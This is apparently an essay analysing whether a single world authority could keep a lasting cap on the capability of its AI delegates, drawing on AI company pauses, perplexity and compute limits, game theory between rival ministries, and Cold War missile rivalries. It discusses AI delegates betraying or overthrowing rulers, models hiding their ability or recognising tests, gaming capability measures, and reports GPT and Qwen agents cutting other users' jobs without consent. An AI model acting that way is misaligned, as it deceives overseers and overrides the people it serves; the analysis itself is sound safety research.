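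Unused discoveries would change this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a limit on new AI models doesn't stop companies from finding better ways to train them. The unused methods pile up, and a company that later breaks the limit or operates under a looser one can catch up very quickly. Under a single ruling authority, lifting the limit would bring many years of gains at once, and the temptation to lift it would grow every year. An authority that wanted its limit to last would therefore have to restrict research on AI methods too.

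### Delay and risk

Slower growth may hardly matter to a very patient ruler. If resources are finite, growth has to end eventually. Suppose the economy can never be more than a million times its present size. It would reach that size in about 283 years at 5% a year and 352 years at 4%. A limit that slowed growth from 5% to 4% would therefore delay the mature economy by about 69 years and make no difference after that. If the mature economy then lasted a billion years, the delay would be less than a ten-millionth of the total.

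Bostrom made a similar comparison in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated that every second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses at least 100 trillion potential human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a utilitarian who counts all future lives equally should care much more about whether people ever settle them than about when. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 10 million years is 1% of a billion.

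This weakens an earlier argument for lifting the cap. That argument was that the authority risks betrayal only once but gains from abler delegates every year, so the gains eventually outweigh any fixed loss. But if growth has a ceiling, the authority can gain at most about 69 years of mature output from faster growth, and it could lose a billion years of output to a betrayal. In that case, it should refuse even a 1 in 10 million chance of betrayal.

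Although patience makes slow progress much easier to accept, it makes permanent waste matter more. If the cap still made all work 10% less efficient after growth had ended, the authority would lose a tenth of nearly everything it would ever have. Avoiding that would be worth a one-time risk of up to about 10% of losing everything.

Bostrom's comparison also concerns existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of what the future could hold. Overthrowing a ruler may cause neither. If the rebels would use the galaxies nine-tenths as well as the ruler would, a ruler who cared only about human welfare would lose only a tenth of the future's value. More capable delegates might also prevent other catastrophes, such as an engineered epidemic. If the cap increased those dangers by more than it reduced the danger of betrayal, Bostrom's argument would favour lifting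 it.

### People who want results now

A less patient ruler would reach a different answer. A ruler who discounts future benefits by 2% a year would value a benefit 69 years away at about a quarter of the same benefit today, so the delay would reduce the mature economy's value to them by about three-quarters.

Bostrom also considers the view that only people who already exist count. Speed then matters a great deal, because they may die before the benefits arrive. Suppose uncapped research would find a treatment for ageing ten years sooner, and the treatment would save 40 million of the roughly 60 million people who now die each year. The delay would mean 400 million more deaths, which is 5% of the world's 8 billion people, so on this view it would be worth accepting up to a 5% risk of a betrayal that killed everyone. An elderly human ruler might also have a personal reason to take that risk.

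Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, warn against slowing AI lightly because AI could bring new cures and abundant robotic labour, but they still want the United States to prepare in case it has to. Semafor's *View* argues that existing AI could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today, given enough data centres. If so, citizens would give up fairly little at first under a cap near today's frontier.

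Citizens of a singleton would also have no richer country to compare themselves with, so they might never notice a lost percentage point of growth. They would notice a disease that killed their relatives, so public pressure would probably concentrate on medicine. The authority could respond with a narrow exemption for medicine and keep the cap elsewhere.

### Whether decay would loosen the cap

The calculation for a patient ruler assumes that the authority still works properly after hundreds of years. Hanson argues that large systems without competitors tend to decay, which is a reason to doubt this assumption. If decay stopped growth when the economy was only a thousand times its present size, the authority would lose 99.9% of what it could have had, and waiting longer would not help.

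The cap might survive decay, because ageing systems, like the old software in Hanson's example, also become hard to change. Programmers in the 1960s stored years as two digits to save memory, and many programs still did so in the 1990s, long after memory had become cheap. A cap could survive in the same way if every budget, law and laboratory test were based on it. In Hanson's example of nuclear power, the strict rules also lasted while the industry stagnated.

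But decay would also make the delegates' work harder. A tax code with 1,000 rules has about 500,000 pairs of rules that might conflict, while one with 10,000 rules has about 50 million. A delegate held at a fixed level of ability might manage the smaller code but fail at the larger one. The authority would then have to simplify the code or use a more capable delegate, and Hanson's examples suggest that simplifying gets harder as a system ages.

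Enforcement could decay too. A law can remain in place without any effort, but enforcing it requires people to keep inspecting laboratories, updating tests and punishing ministries that cheat. The most likely result may therefore be a cap that everyone still officially accepts but hardly anyone checks. This is a guess, because Hanson's examples concern how well old systems perform and adapt, not whether a safety limit survived.

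### The limits that AI companies set themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI are the closest current example of developers limiting their own systems at a continuing cost. Both have rivals, so their behaviour is poor evidence of what a single ruling authority would do.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted this. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and to fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO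 Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Amodei also recommended that the law make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones, longer than Anthropic's own 14 days.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if the company kept it up throughout the period when AI progress accelerates, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

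Anthropic delays the training run once, which is like losing output, but the wait applies again to every new model, which is like losing growth. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model of AI progress and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Both the 14-day and 60-day waits have limited effects because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

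A wait of fixed length also gives up more progress as progress speeds up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI. Two weeks of waiting would therefore give up about as much progress as four weeks would have a year before. A singleton that capped its AI researchers would probably avoid most of this increase in lost progress.

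OpenAI has had a similar experience. According to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026), one of its internal models connected to the internet during training on 20 September because of a fault in the network filters. The company paused training and testing of its most capable models, then resumed training 11 days later. OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. By December, its revenue had barely grown in two months, and its president, Greg Brockman, reportedly told staff that revenue was now their "north star".

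Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, propose rising ceilings, with a company having to show that its safeguards are good enough before it passes each one. The test at the first ceiling would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Infobae observes that, by the companies' own account, they lose business if they slow down alone but not if they slow down together. A singleton would resemble companies that slow down together, so it would avoid the part of the cost that comes from competition.

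Some reasons not to stop would remain even without rivals. Amodei gives three for opposing a pause: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first depends on rivals. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone, and presumes he would not. A ruler who shared Amodei's other two beliefs might lift a cap without any competition.

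It is also hard to check whether a company keeps a limit it sets itself. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see when training starts. It still accepts that the delay is real, because the company had already described a delay of more than a month in its filing to go public, where a false statement could have legal consequences.

### How a cap can rise unnoticed

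An authority might lose its cap without ever deciding that it is too burdensome. The people the cap burdens have reason to look for ways around it, and each small change may seem harmless.

Exceptions are the simplest way around a limit. Suppose the authority exempts 2% of its remaining capped delegates each year. Each year's change looks small, but after 35 years more than half the original workforce is exempt. Anthropic's Project Glasswing grew much faster, quadrupling its membership in two months. An exemption can also widen without a new decision if the people using it interpret it generously. For example, Anthropic exempts safety research from its 14-day wait, but a better method of training models to follow instructions could make them both safer and more useful.

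Better tools can also make a delegate more capable without changing the delegate. Two copies of a model that share notes can do much better than one alone, as in the web-search experiment by Hu and colleagues. Inspectors who tested each copy alone would see no change. The same problem arises when a ministry gives its delegates better databases, more memory or more time to think. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that companies were turning to longer reasoning at the time of use to improve their systems, which would undermine laws based on the scale of a model's first stage of training.

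The choice of measure may matter most. Developers would calculate perplexity, the score OpenAI prefers, after that first stage. If a model gives probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*N*</sub> to the *N* pieces of text that actually come next,

perplexity = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*N*</sub>)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>.

A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Better predictors have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability works as a minimum perplexity.

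Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he warned that companies could easily game the measure. To show how much it misses, he compared OpenAI's models on loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, and on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests:

| Model | Loss (lower means better prediction) | Capability score |
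|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also worried that limiting only the first stage of training would lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to chase scores or pursue unwanted goals. A poorly chosen cap could therefore fail to limit delegates and also make them less loyal.

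Larsen and colleagues describe a crude way to cheat a perplexity limit. A model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. If it gives Z a probability of zero, the first Z in the test makes its perplexity infinite, so it appears to have no ability. Inspectors would catch this trick but might miss subtler ones. They might also struggle to decide whether an unusual training method was cheating or just a new idea. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would help if a reasonable third party judged compliance and improved the rules over time.

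Even honestly reported perplexity scores can mislead when models divide text differently. AI models read text in fragments called tokens, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one in sixteen. A model that reads the word as one token has a perplexity of 16 on it, while a model that reads it as two tokens, each with a probability of one in four, has a perplexity of 4. An authority could avoid this problem by measuring perplexity per word or per letter.

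Limiting computing power looked better than testing a delegate that might hide its ability, but it also becomes less reliable over time. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some at the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That is less than a tenth of the cap Aguirre proposed in 2025. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. If such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after ten years a fixed limit would allow systems that would originally have needed 1,024 times that limit. The authority would have to keep lowering the limit or stop the improvements.

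Good safety results could also weaken the case for a cap. In Anthropic's automated tests, larger recent models showed slightly less misaligned behaviour: scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. A ruler could take this as evidence that more capable delegates are more loyal. But Kaplan cautions that models have also become better at recognising tests, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

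Kaplan would combine several checks, including capability tests after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and outside auditors who work inside the company. The auditors can help only if they have real access. thezvi reports that AI companies have promised evaluators employee-level access but have not fully provided it, partly to protect trade secrets. A singleton would have no competitors to keep secrets from, but its ministries might still hide their methods from the inspectors.

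An authority could also store a copy of a delegate from the year it set the cap, along with the tools of that time. Every few years, inspectors could give the old delegate and a current one the same real jobs, with the current one using everything it normally has. If the current delegate did much better, the cap would have risen in practice, whatever the official score was. Equal results would be weaker evidence that the cap had held, since the current delegate might be holding back.

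## Whether factions inside one authority bid up the capability of their subordinates

A ministry that hides its methods from inspectors may be hiding subordinates more capable than its rivals have. Such subordinates would help it win arguments over budgets and policy, and would put it in the best position to take over if the central authority ever split. Rival heirs to a ruler would have the same incentive, and so would separate AI systems that governed together. Since everyone would share the risk of betrayal, the limit on capability could fail even if the authority as a whole wanted to keep it.

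### A game between two ministries

Suppose two equally strong ministries, A and B, each decide every year whether to keep their delegates under the cap. These payoffs are invented:

| | B keeps the cap | B lifts the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the cap | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A lifts the cap | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

A ministry that lifts the cap gains 1 point this year, whatever the other ministry does. The other loses 2 points, because it has less influence and faces more danger of betrayal. If both think only about this year, both lift the cap and get 2 points each, although they would have had 3 each by keeping it.

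Ministries that expect to deal with each other for a long time can do better. Suppose each keeps the cap until it catches the other cheating, then lifts its own for good. Let δ be the discount factor, meaning how much a point next year is worth compared with a point now. Keeping the cap for ever is worth 3 / (1 − δ). Cheating brings 4 points in the first year and 2 in every later year, so restraint pays if

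3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. Almost any official would meet that condition, since it only requires next year to matter half as much as this year.

The condition is much stricter if cheating goes unnoticed for longer. A ministry that cheats undetected for five years gets 4 points in each of those years and 2 points a year afterwards. Restraint is then at least as good as cheating only if δ<sup>5</sup> ≥ 0.5, which means δ must be at least 0.87. In general, a point received in the year retaliation starts must be worth at least half a point today.

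How quickly inspectors must catch cheating therefore depends on how patient the factions are. A ministry that discounts the future by 2% a year would keep the cap even if inspectors took 35 years to catch it cheating. But a minister who has a 20% chance of losing office each year, and doesn't care what happens afterwards, has a discount factor of at most 0.8, so inspectors would have to catch that minister within three years. An AI system that expected to run its ministry indefinitely might be easier to restrain.

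Surprise inspections work slightly better than scheduled ones. If inspectors visit every five years, a ministry can start cheating just after they leave. If they instead have a chance *p* of catching it each year, restraint pays when

δ ≥ 1 / (1 + *p*).

With a 20% chance each year, which is still one visit every five years on average, the threshold falls from 0.87 to 0.83.

Retaliation is a poor way to enforce a cap, because a single false accusation would end the cap. If inspectors wrongly accused someone in 2% of years, the cap would have about an even chance of lasting 34 years. A central authority can do better by fining the cheat instead. A fine of more than 5 points would cancel the gain from five years of undetected cheating while leaving the cap in place.

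All this assumes that the cheated ministry survives to retaliate, or that the centre is strong enough to collect the fine. Five years with secretly superior delegates might be enough to seize power. Suppose a successful coup gives the cheat all 6 points a year and a failed one leaves it with 2. If the chance of success is above 25%, the cheat can expect more than 3 points a year afterwards, so it will cheat however patient it is. Inspectors therefore have to find stronger delegates before those delegates can win a coup, which may be much sooner than the deadline implied by the discount factor.

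### Jupiter, Thor and Polaris

The rivalry between the US armed services in the 1950s is a well-documented case of factions bidding up capability, though of missiles rather than subordinates. In 1955 a panel of scientists advised President Eisenhower to build an intermediate-range missile to counter the Soviet Union. *Whose Role is it Anyway?* (Deveraux 2021) describes how the services competed to build it. A 1954 agreement let the Army build missiles for its "zone of combat operations" but did not define the zone's size, and the Army soon decided that the zone was large enough to justify a range of 1,500 miles.

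Defense Secretary Charles Wilson approved both the Air Force's Thor and a joint Army-Navy missile called Jupiter instead of choosing between the services. Eisenhower agreed "with some qualms". In April 1956 he asked the Army's chief of staff, Maxwell Taylor, what use the Army had for a missile with such a long range. Taylor admitted that the Army had no clear proposals yet but asked the president not to shut it out, which is strong evidence that the Army wanted the capability before it had a use for it.

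The Air Force then asked for a cap on the Army's missiles. In November 1956 Wilson gave the Air Force sole use of land-based intermediate-range missiles and told the Army not to plan on using any missile with a range over 200 miles. This absolute cap on capability lasted less than a year. The Army asked for a 500-mile missile the next summer. Eisenhower told officials in August that no service should feel bound by a rigid ceiling, and in October he and a new defense secretary let the Army go ahead. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik ten days earlier, but Eisenhower had already called the Army's request sensible in his diary.

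Jupiter also continued after the order, although the Army could no longer use it. In February 1958 a scientific adviser told Eisenhower that Thor and Jupiter were technically "almost identical", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. The United States deployed both anyway, Thor in Britain and Jupiter in Italy and Turkey. Time's *The Big Miss in Missiles* reported that the Navy and the Air Force had each spent $200 million on another pair of missiles with practically the same range, speed and power.

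The Navy left the Jupiter missile project in 1956 because liquid fuel was impractical on a submarine, and built the solid-fuelled Polaris instead. Harvey Sapolsky, a political scientist who wrote a history of Polaris, attributes its development to the Navy's fear of losing the nuclear mission entirely to the Air Force (The Wilson Quarterly's *Let 'Em Fight*). The first version went to sea in 1960, three years ahead of schedule.

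The Navy had to pay for Polaris largely out of its own budget. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Selling a Strategy* estimates that the programme took 97% of the growth in that budget between 1956 and 1961. The Navy cancelled two other missiles and a seaplane to help pay for it. Its choice suggests that a faction will spend heavily on something that secures its place, so a singleton might fail to restrain its ministries by charging them for stronger delegates.

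These services did not fear that their missiles would turn against them, and the cost they shared was mostly money. The case therefore shows how strong the incentive to bid can be, but not whether a shared fear of betrayal would have restrained them.

### The competing agencies of Nazi Germany

Hitler presided over rival agencies with overlapping responsibilities. The German army was developing the V-2 rocket when the air force, the Luftwaffe, began work on the V-1 flying bomb. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, attributes the V-1 partly to the Luftwaffe's concern that the army's rocket would take over its strategic role. The V-1 was far cheaper than the V-2 and carried a similar one-ton warhead.

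The rivalry also slowed the work. German planners meant to have the V-1's launch sites ready by December 1943, but the bombing did not begin until June 1944. EBSCO's *German V-1 and V-2 Weapons Are Deployed* lists the rivalry between the two teams, and their competition for labour and materials, among the causes of the delay. The two services had cooperated earlier, when the Luftwaffe helped the army build its rocket centre at Peenemünde.

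Both services lost control of their weapons to the SS in early 1945. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had put indirect pressure on the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun to join in 1940, according to the National WWII Museum. Von Braun's superior advised him not to refuse, because the army's programme was struggling for priority and needed to avoid making enemies. A faction that builds a more capable subordinate may therefore lose it to a rival.

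### How much the foreign enemy mattered

Both countries had powerful enemies, so neither case shows what factions would do without one. According to the Atlantic Council, Sapolsky counts the Soviet threat and the rivalry between services as separate causes of Polaris's success, along with the modest goals set for the first version. *Success and successors* (Spinardi, 1994) likewise traces the programme's urgency both to Soviet weapons and to the Navy's wish to establish its right to ballistic missiles before the Air Force dominated them.

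*The politics of innovative military doctrine* (Cote, 1996) compares two American submarine missiles, Polaris and the later Trident II. The Soviet threat to America's land-based missiles and bombers was roughly the same in both periods, but the services competed fiercely over Polaris and cooperated over Trident II. Only Polaris changed American nuclear doctrine and pushed the Air Force to make its own weapons harder to destroy. Cote concludes that relations between the services explain the difference better than the services' relations with civilian leaders or disputes inside the Navy.

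Cote's result supports the view that rivalry has an effect of its own. But the Navy also built Trident II without a fight against the Air Force. The services still acquired the new capability when they cooperated, though cooperation changed how they used it. There are only two cases, from different decades, so other explanations are possible.

The Soviet threat probably created the demand for a long-range missile, and rivalry between the services probably led more of them to insist on having one. A singleton would face no such outside threat. Its factions could still compete over whatever the authority valued, such as cures, security or economic growth, but they would find it harder to explain why the work was urgent.

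### Rivals who hold each other down

Rivalry can also help a ruler keep subordinates weak. The Air Force reported the Army's ambitions to Wilson and proposed the 200-mile limit. Sapolsky argues that civilian leaders should encourage such fights, because the Air Force and the Army may reveal weaknesses that the Navy would rather hide. Civilians also find it easier to overrule one service when another takes their side.

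On this view, factions that cooperate are a greater danger to a ruler than factions that compete. *Bad Idea*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the American military services learned after the 1950s to stop criticising each other and push together for a larger total budget. It compares them to companies that fix prices. Before that, when the total was tight, each service had attacked the others' shares. Ministries might similarly agree to raise the cap if citizens bore most of the risk, since every ministry could then gain. In the game above they would not, because each gets 3 points under the cap and 2 without it.

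Some dictators have organised their armies so that the parts watch each other. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had a regular army, a Republican Guard to watch it and a Special Republican Guard to watch the Republican Guard. No coup removed him, and he stayed in power until a foreign invasion in 2003. Mattingly's *The Decline of Factions in the PLA* notes that armies organised to prevent coups may fight poorly against outsiders. A world authority would have no foreign army to fight, so it could have its services watch each other with less risk than Saddam faced.

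This method keeps the services roughly equal, but it doesn't determine how capable they are. Two AI security services that both score 60 balance each other as well as two that score 90. If one secretly reaches 70, the ruler has to bring it back down or raise the other. Raising the other is quicker, but a ruler who keeps doing it will end up with no cap. An unbalanced contest can end with the ruler's overthrow, as it did in Japan when some domains rearmed with imported rifles and overthrew the shogun.

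Factions may not want the most capable subordinates. Mattingly studied factions inside China's army, the PLA, and found that under Hu Jintao, who led China from 2002 to 2012, officers who had served with General Xu Caihou were over 50 percentage points more likely than average to become full generals. They were also about 50 points less likely to have combat experience. Xu took enormous bribes for promotions, so his faction favored money and loyalty over competence.

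Xi Jinping largely broke these networks. Under him, officers with ties to Xi were more likely than average to be promoted, but officers with ties to the army's top generals were not. This is good evidence that a central leader can weaken factions without abolishing the army, but weaker evidence that the factions stay weak, since the generals expelled in 2025 included one of Xi's former associates.

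Mattingly's evidence also suggests a difference between human factions and AI ones. Xu's clients could pay him, and an able officer with other prospects might have depended less on his help. An AI delegate doesn't need a patron for its career. A ministry that believed its delegates were equally loyal at every level of ability would have no reason to choose the weaker ones.

### When an AI authority would have factions

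A council of human rulers would probably have factions from the beginning. Its members would run different departments, favour different heirs and expect to leave office at different times. They would resemble the American service chiefs, except that each might command millions of AI delegates.

Copies of one AI system would start with the same goals, so they would have less reason to lift the cap. Suppose ministry A counts each of B's points as worth *w* of its own. A then gains 1 − 2*w* by lifting the cap, so it keeps the cap whenever *w* is above one half. Two copies with identical goals would have a *w* of 1. If their goals drifted apart, neither would gain by lifting the cap until *w* fell below one half.

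The copies could still drift apart eventually. One that has run the police for fifty years will have learned different things from one that has run the hospitals. *AGI and Lock-in* treats a disagreement that such systems cannot resolve as a warning sign. It proposes starting fresh copies with the original goals, briefing them in different ways and letting them discuss the question. These fresh copies would make good arbitrators between ministries, as long as neither ministry controlled the briefing.

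Copies can also work badly together without being rivals. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of 50 GPT agents chose between two roads. When the researchers warned every agent that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 minutes to 95, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching.

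*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gave groups of nine identical agents eight jobs to complete. Groups running OpenAI's Sol completed 6 on average. They completed 7.25 when each agent also received a different number, but only 5.12 when all nine received the same number. The agents failed because they all reasoned alike, and a small difference between them may be enough to fix that, though Haiku, another model tested, made the same choice whatever numbers it got. An authority might mistake this kind of failure for a lack of ability and ask for stronger delegates when it only needed to give the existing ones different inputs.

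Distant branches are the most likely to become real factions, because a branch near another star would have years of separate experience. Even at the nearest star, news of cheating and the response to it would take a total of about 8.5 years to travel, which raises the discount factor needed for restraint to 0.92. At a hundred light-years, the required factor is 0.997, which only an extremely patient system would have.

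Separate waves of settlers could make coordination permanently impossible, according to *AGI and Lock-in*. Bostrom would not call a world government a singleton if independent colonies were within reach of Earth. So beyond some distance, a branch with its own goals is better described as a foreign power than as a faction.

### One agent for everyone or one each

Each faction would want delegates that worked only for it. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tests what happens when AI agents serve different people who share a limited resource. Its 77 scenarios cover four settings: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue of software changes, and group orders and bookings. In each, it compares a single agent that serves everyone with a team in which each user has their own agent.

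The teams did worse on average than a single agent in all four settings. In the first, between 4 and 16 researchers had more jobs than their shared computing budget could cover. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, a team of Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30%, and a team that could not achieved 7%. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

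One Sonnet agent working for everybody therefore did about as well as a team of Opus agents working for different users. This is encouraging for a ruler who wants to keep a cap on capability, because a better arrangement made up for a weaker model. But if the users had to keep separate agents, each would have had reason to ask for Opus.

GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Groups usually scored higher in the runs where this happened, because someone had to cut the less valuable jobs. In large teams, the more common problem was that no agent took charge. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet agents that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10%.

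Poor communication caused much of the gap. In the group orders, agents often ordered before reading a message about what another user needed. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The agent then honoured the request in 73% of the Opus runs, compared with 46% of plain reruns. In the software queue, Opus agents that knew the manager's order of priorities did better than a single agent that didn't. A singleton could impose such a rule and share its priorities without making any delegate more capable.

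No agent or user in the experiment could obtain a stronger model, so it can't show whether factions would bid up capability. It does show that dividing delegates among users can reduce what the group achieves. Each faction might try to make up that loss with more capable delegates.

### Three ways to stop the bidding

The simplest remedy is for one body to issue every AI delegate. Ministries would borrow delegates from it and have no means to build or retrain their own. Eisenhower came to favour something similar. According to Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, he said in January 1958 that a central organisation should take charge of future missiles, and that field commands, rather than the services, should use them. A month later he said he deeply regretted not having set up the programme that way, and that feelings were now so intense that changes were extremely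 difficult. An authority should therefore create the issuing body before its ministries have their own delegates, which they might resist giving up.

The body that issues the delegates would have to decide what each ministry needed, and the ministries' own advice would be unreliable. *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense* (2026) predicts that an army will recommend artillery and infantry for a target even if a cruise missile would be cheaper, because the services compete for the same budget. A ministry would similarly exaggerate how much of its work capped delegates could not do. The issuing body could test such a claim by giving the job to capped delegates from another ministry.

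The issuer would also be the most dangerous faction if its leaders had ambitions of their own. The SS ended the German rivalry over missiles by taking control of both missile programs, and a ruler would not want unity achieved that way. To reduce this danger, the authority could let the issuer build delegates but not command them, and have outsiders inspect its work.

How well shared inspection works depends on who inspects. In 1957 Wilson told a three-man committee to merge Thor and Jupiter into one missile. Two of its members headed the rival programmes, according to Time. A record published by the advocacy group ICAAD shows that the third later told the National Security Council that it was too early to choose and that both missiles should continue. According to an official Defense Department history, an earlier missile committee had also avoided dividing projects between the services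 because its members represented the services' interests.

Inspectors who belong to the faction under suspicion are worse still. Mattingly describes how Hu Jintao twice asked the army's own disciplinary body to investigate Gu Junshan, a corrupt general whom Xu protected. Nothing happened until Hu brought in civilian investigators. The Air Force, by contrast, was eager to investigate the Army. This suggests letting rival ministries inspect each other and report separately. They would make some false accusations, so a neutral body would have to check the evidence before anyone paid a fine.

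The third remedy is to make delegates loyal to the whole authority, so that they report a ministry that breaks the cap. This would help even if their loyalty were unreliable. If a secret project used 100 delegates and each had an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one did so would be over 99%. But 100 copies of one model might all report it or all stay silent, and the chance could then be as low as 5%. The authority would therefore do better to use several designs. It would also help to let delegates contact inspectors directly, because other agents can ignore one that objects, as in the experiments by Shen and colleagues.
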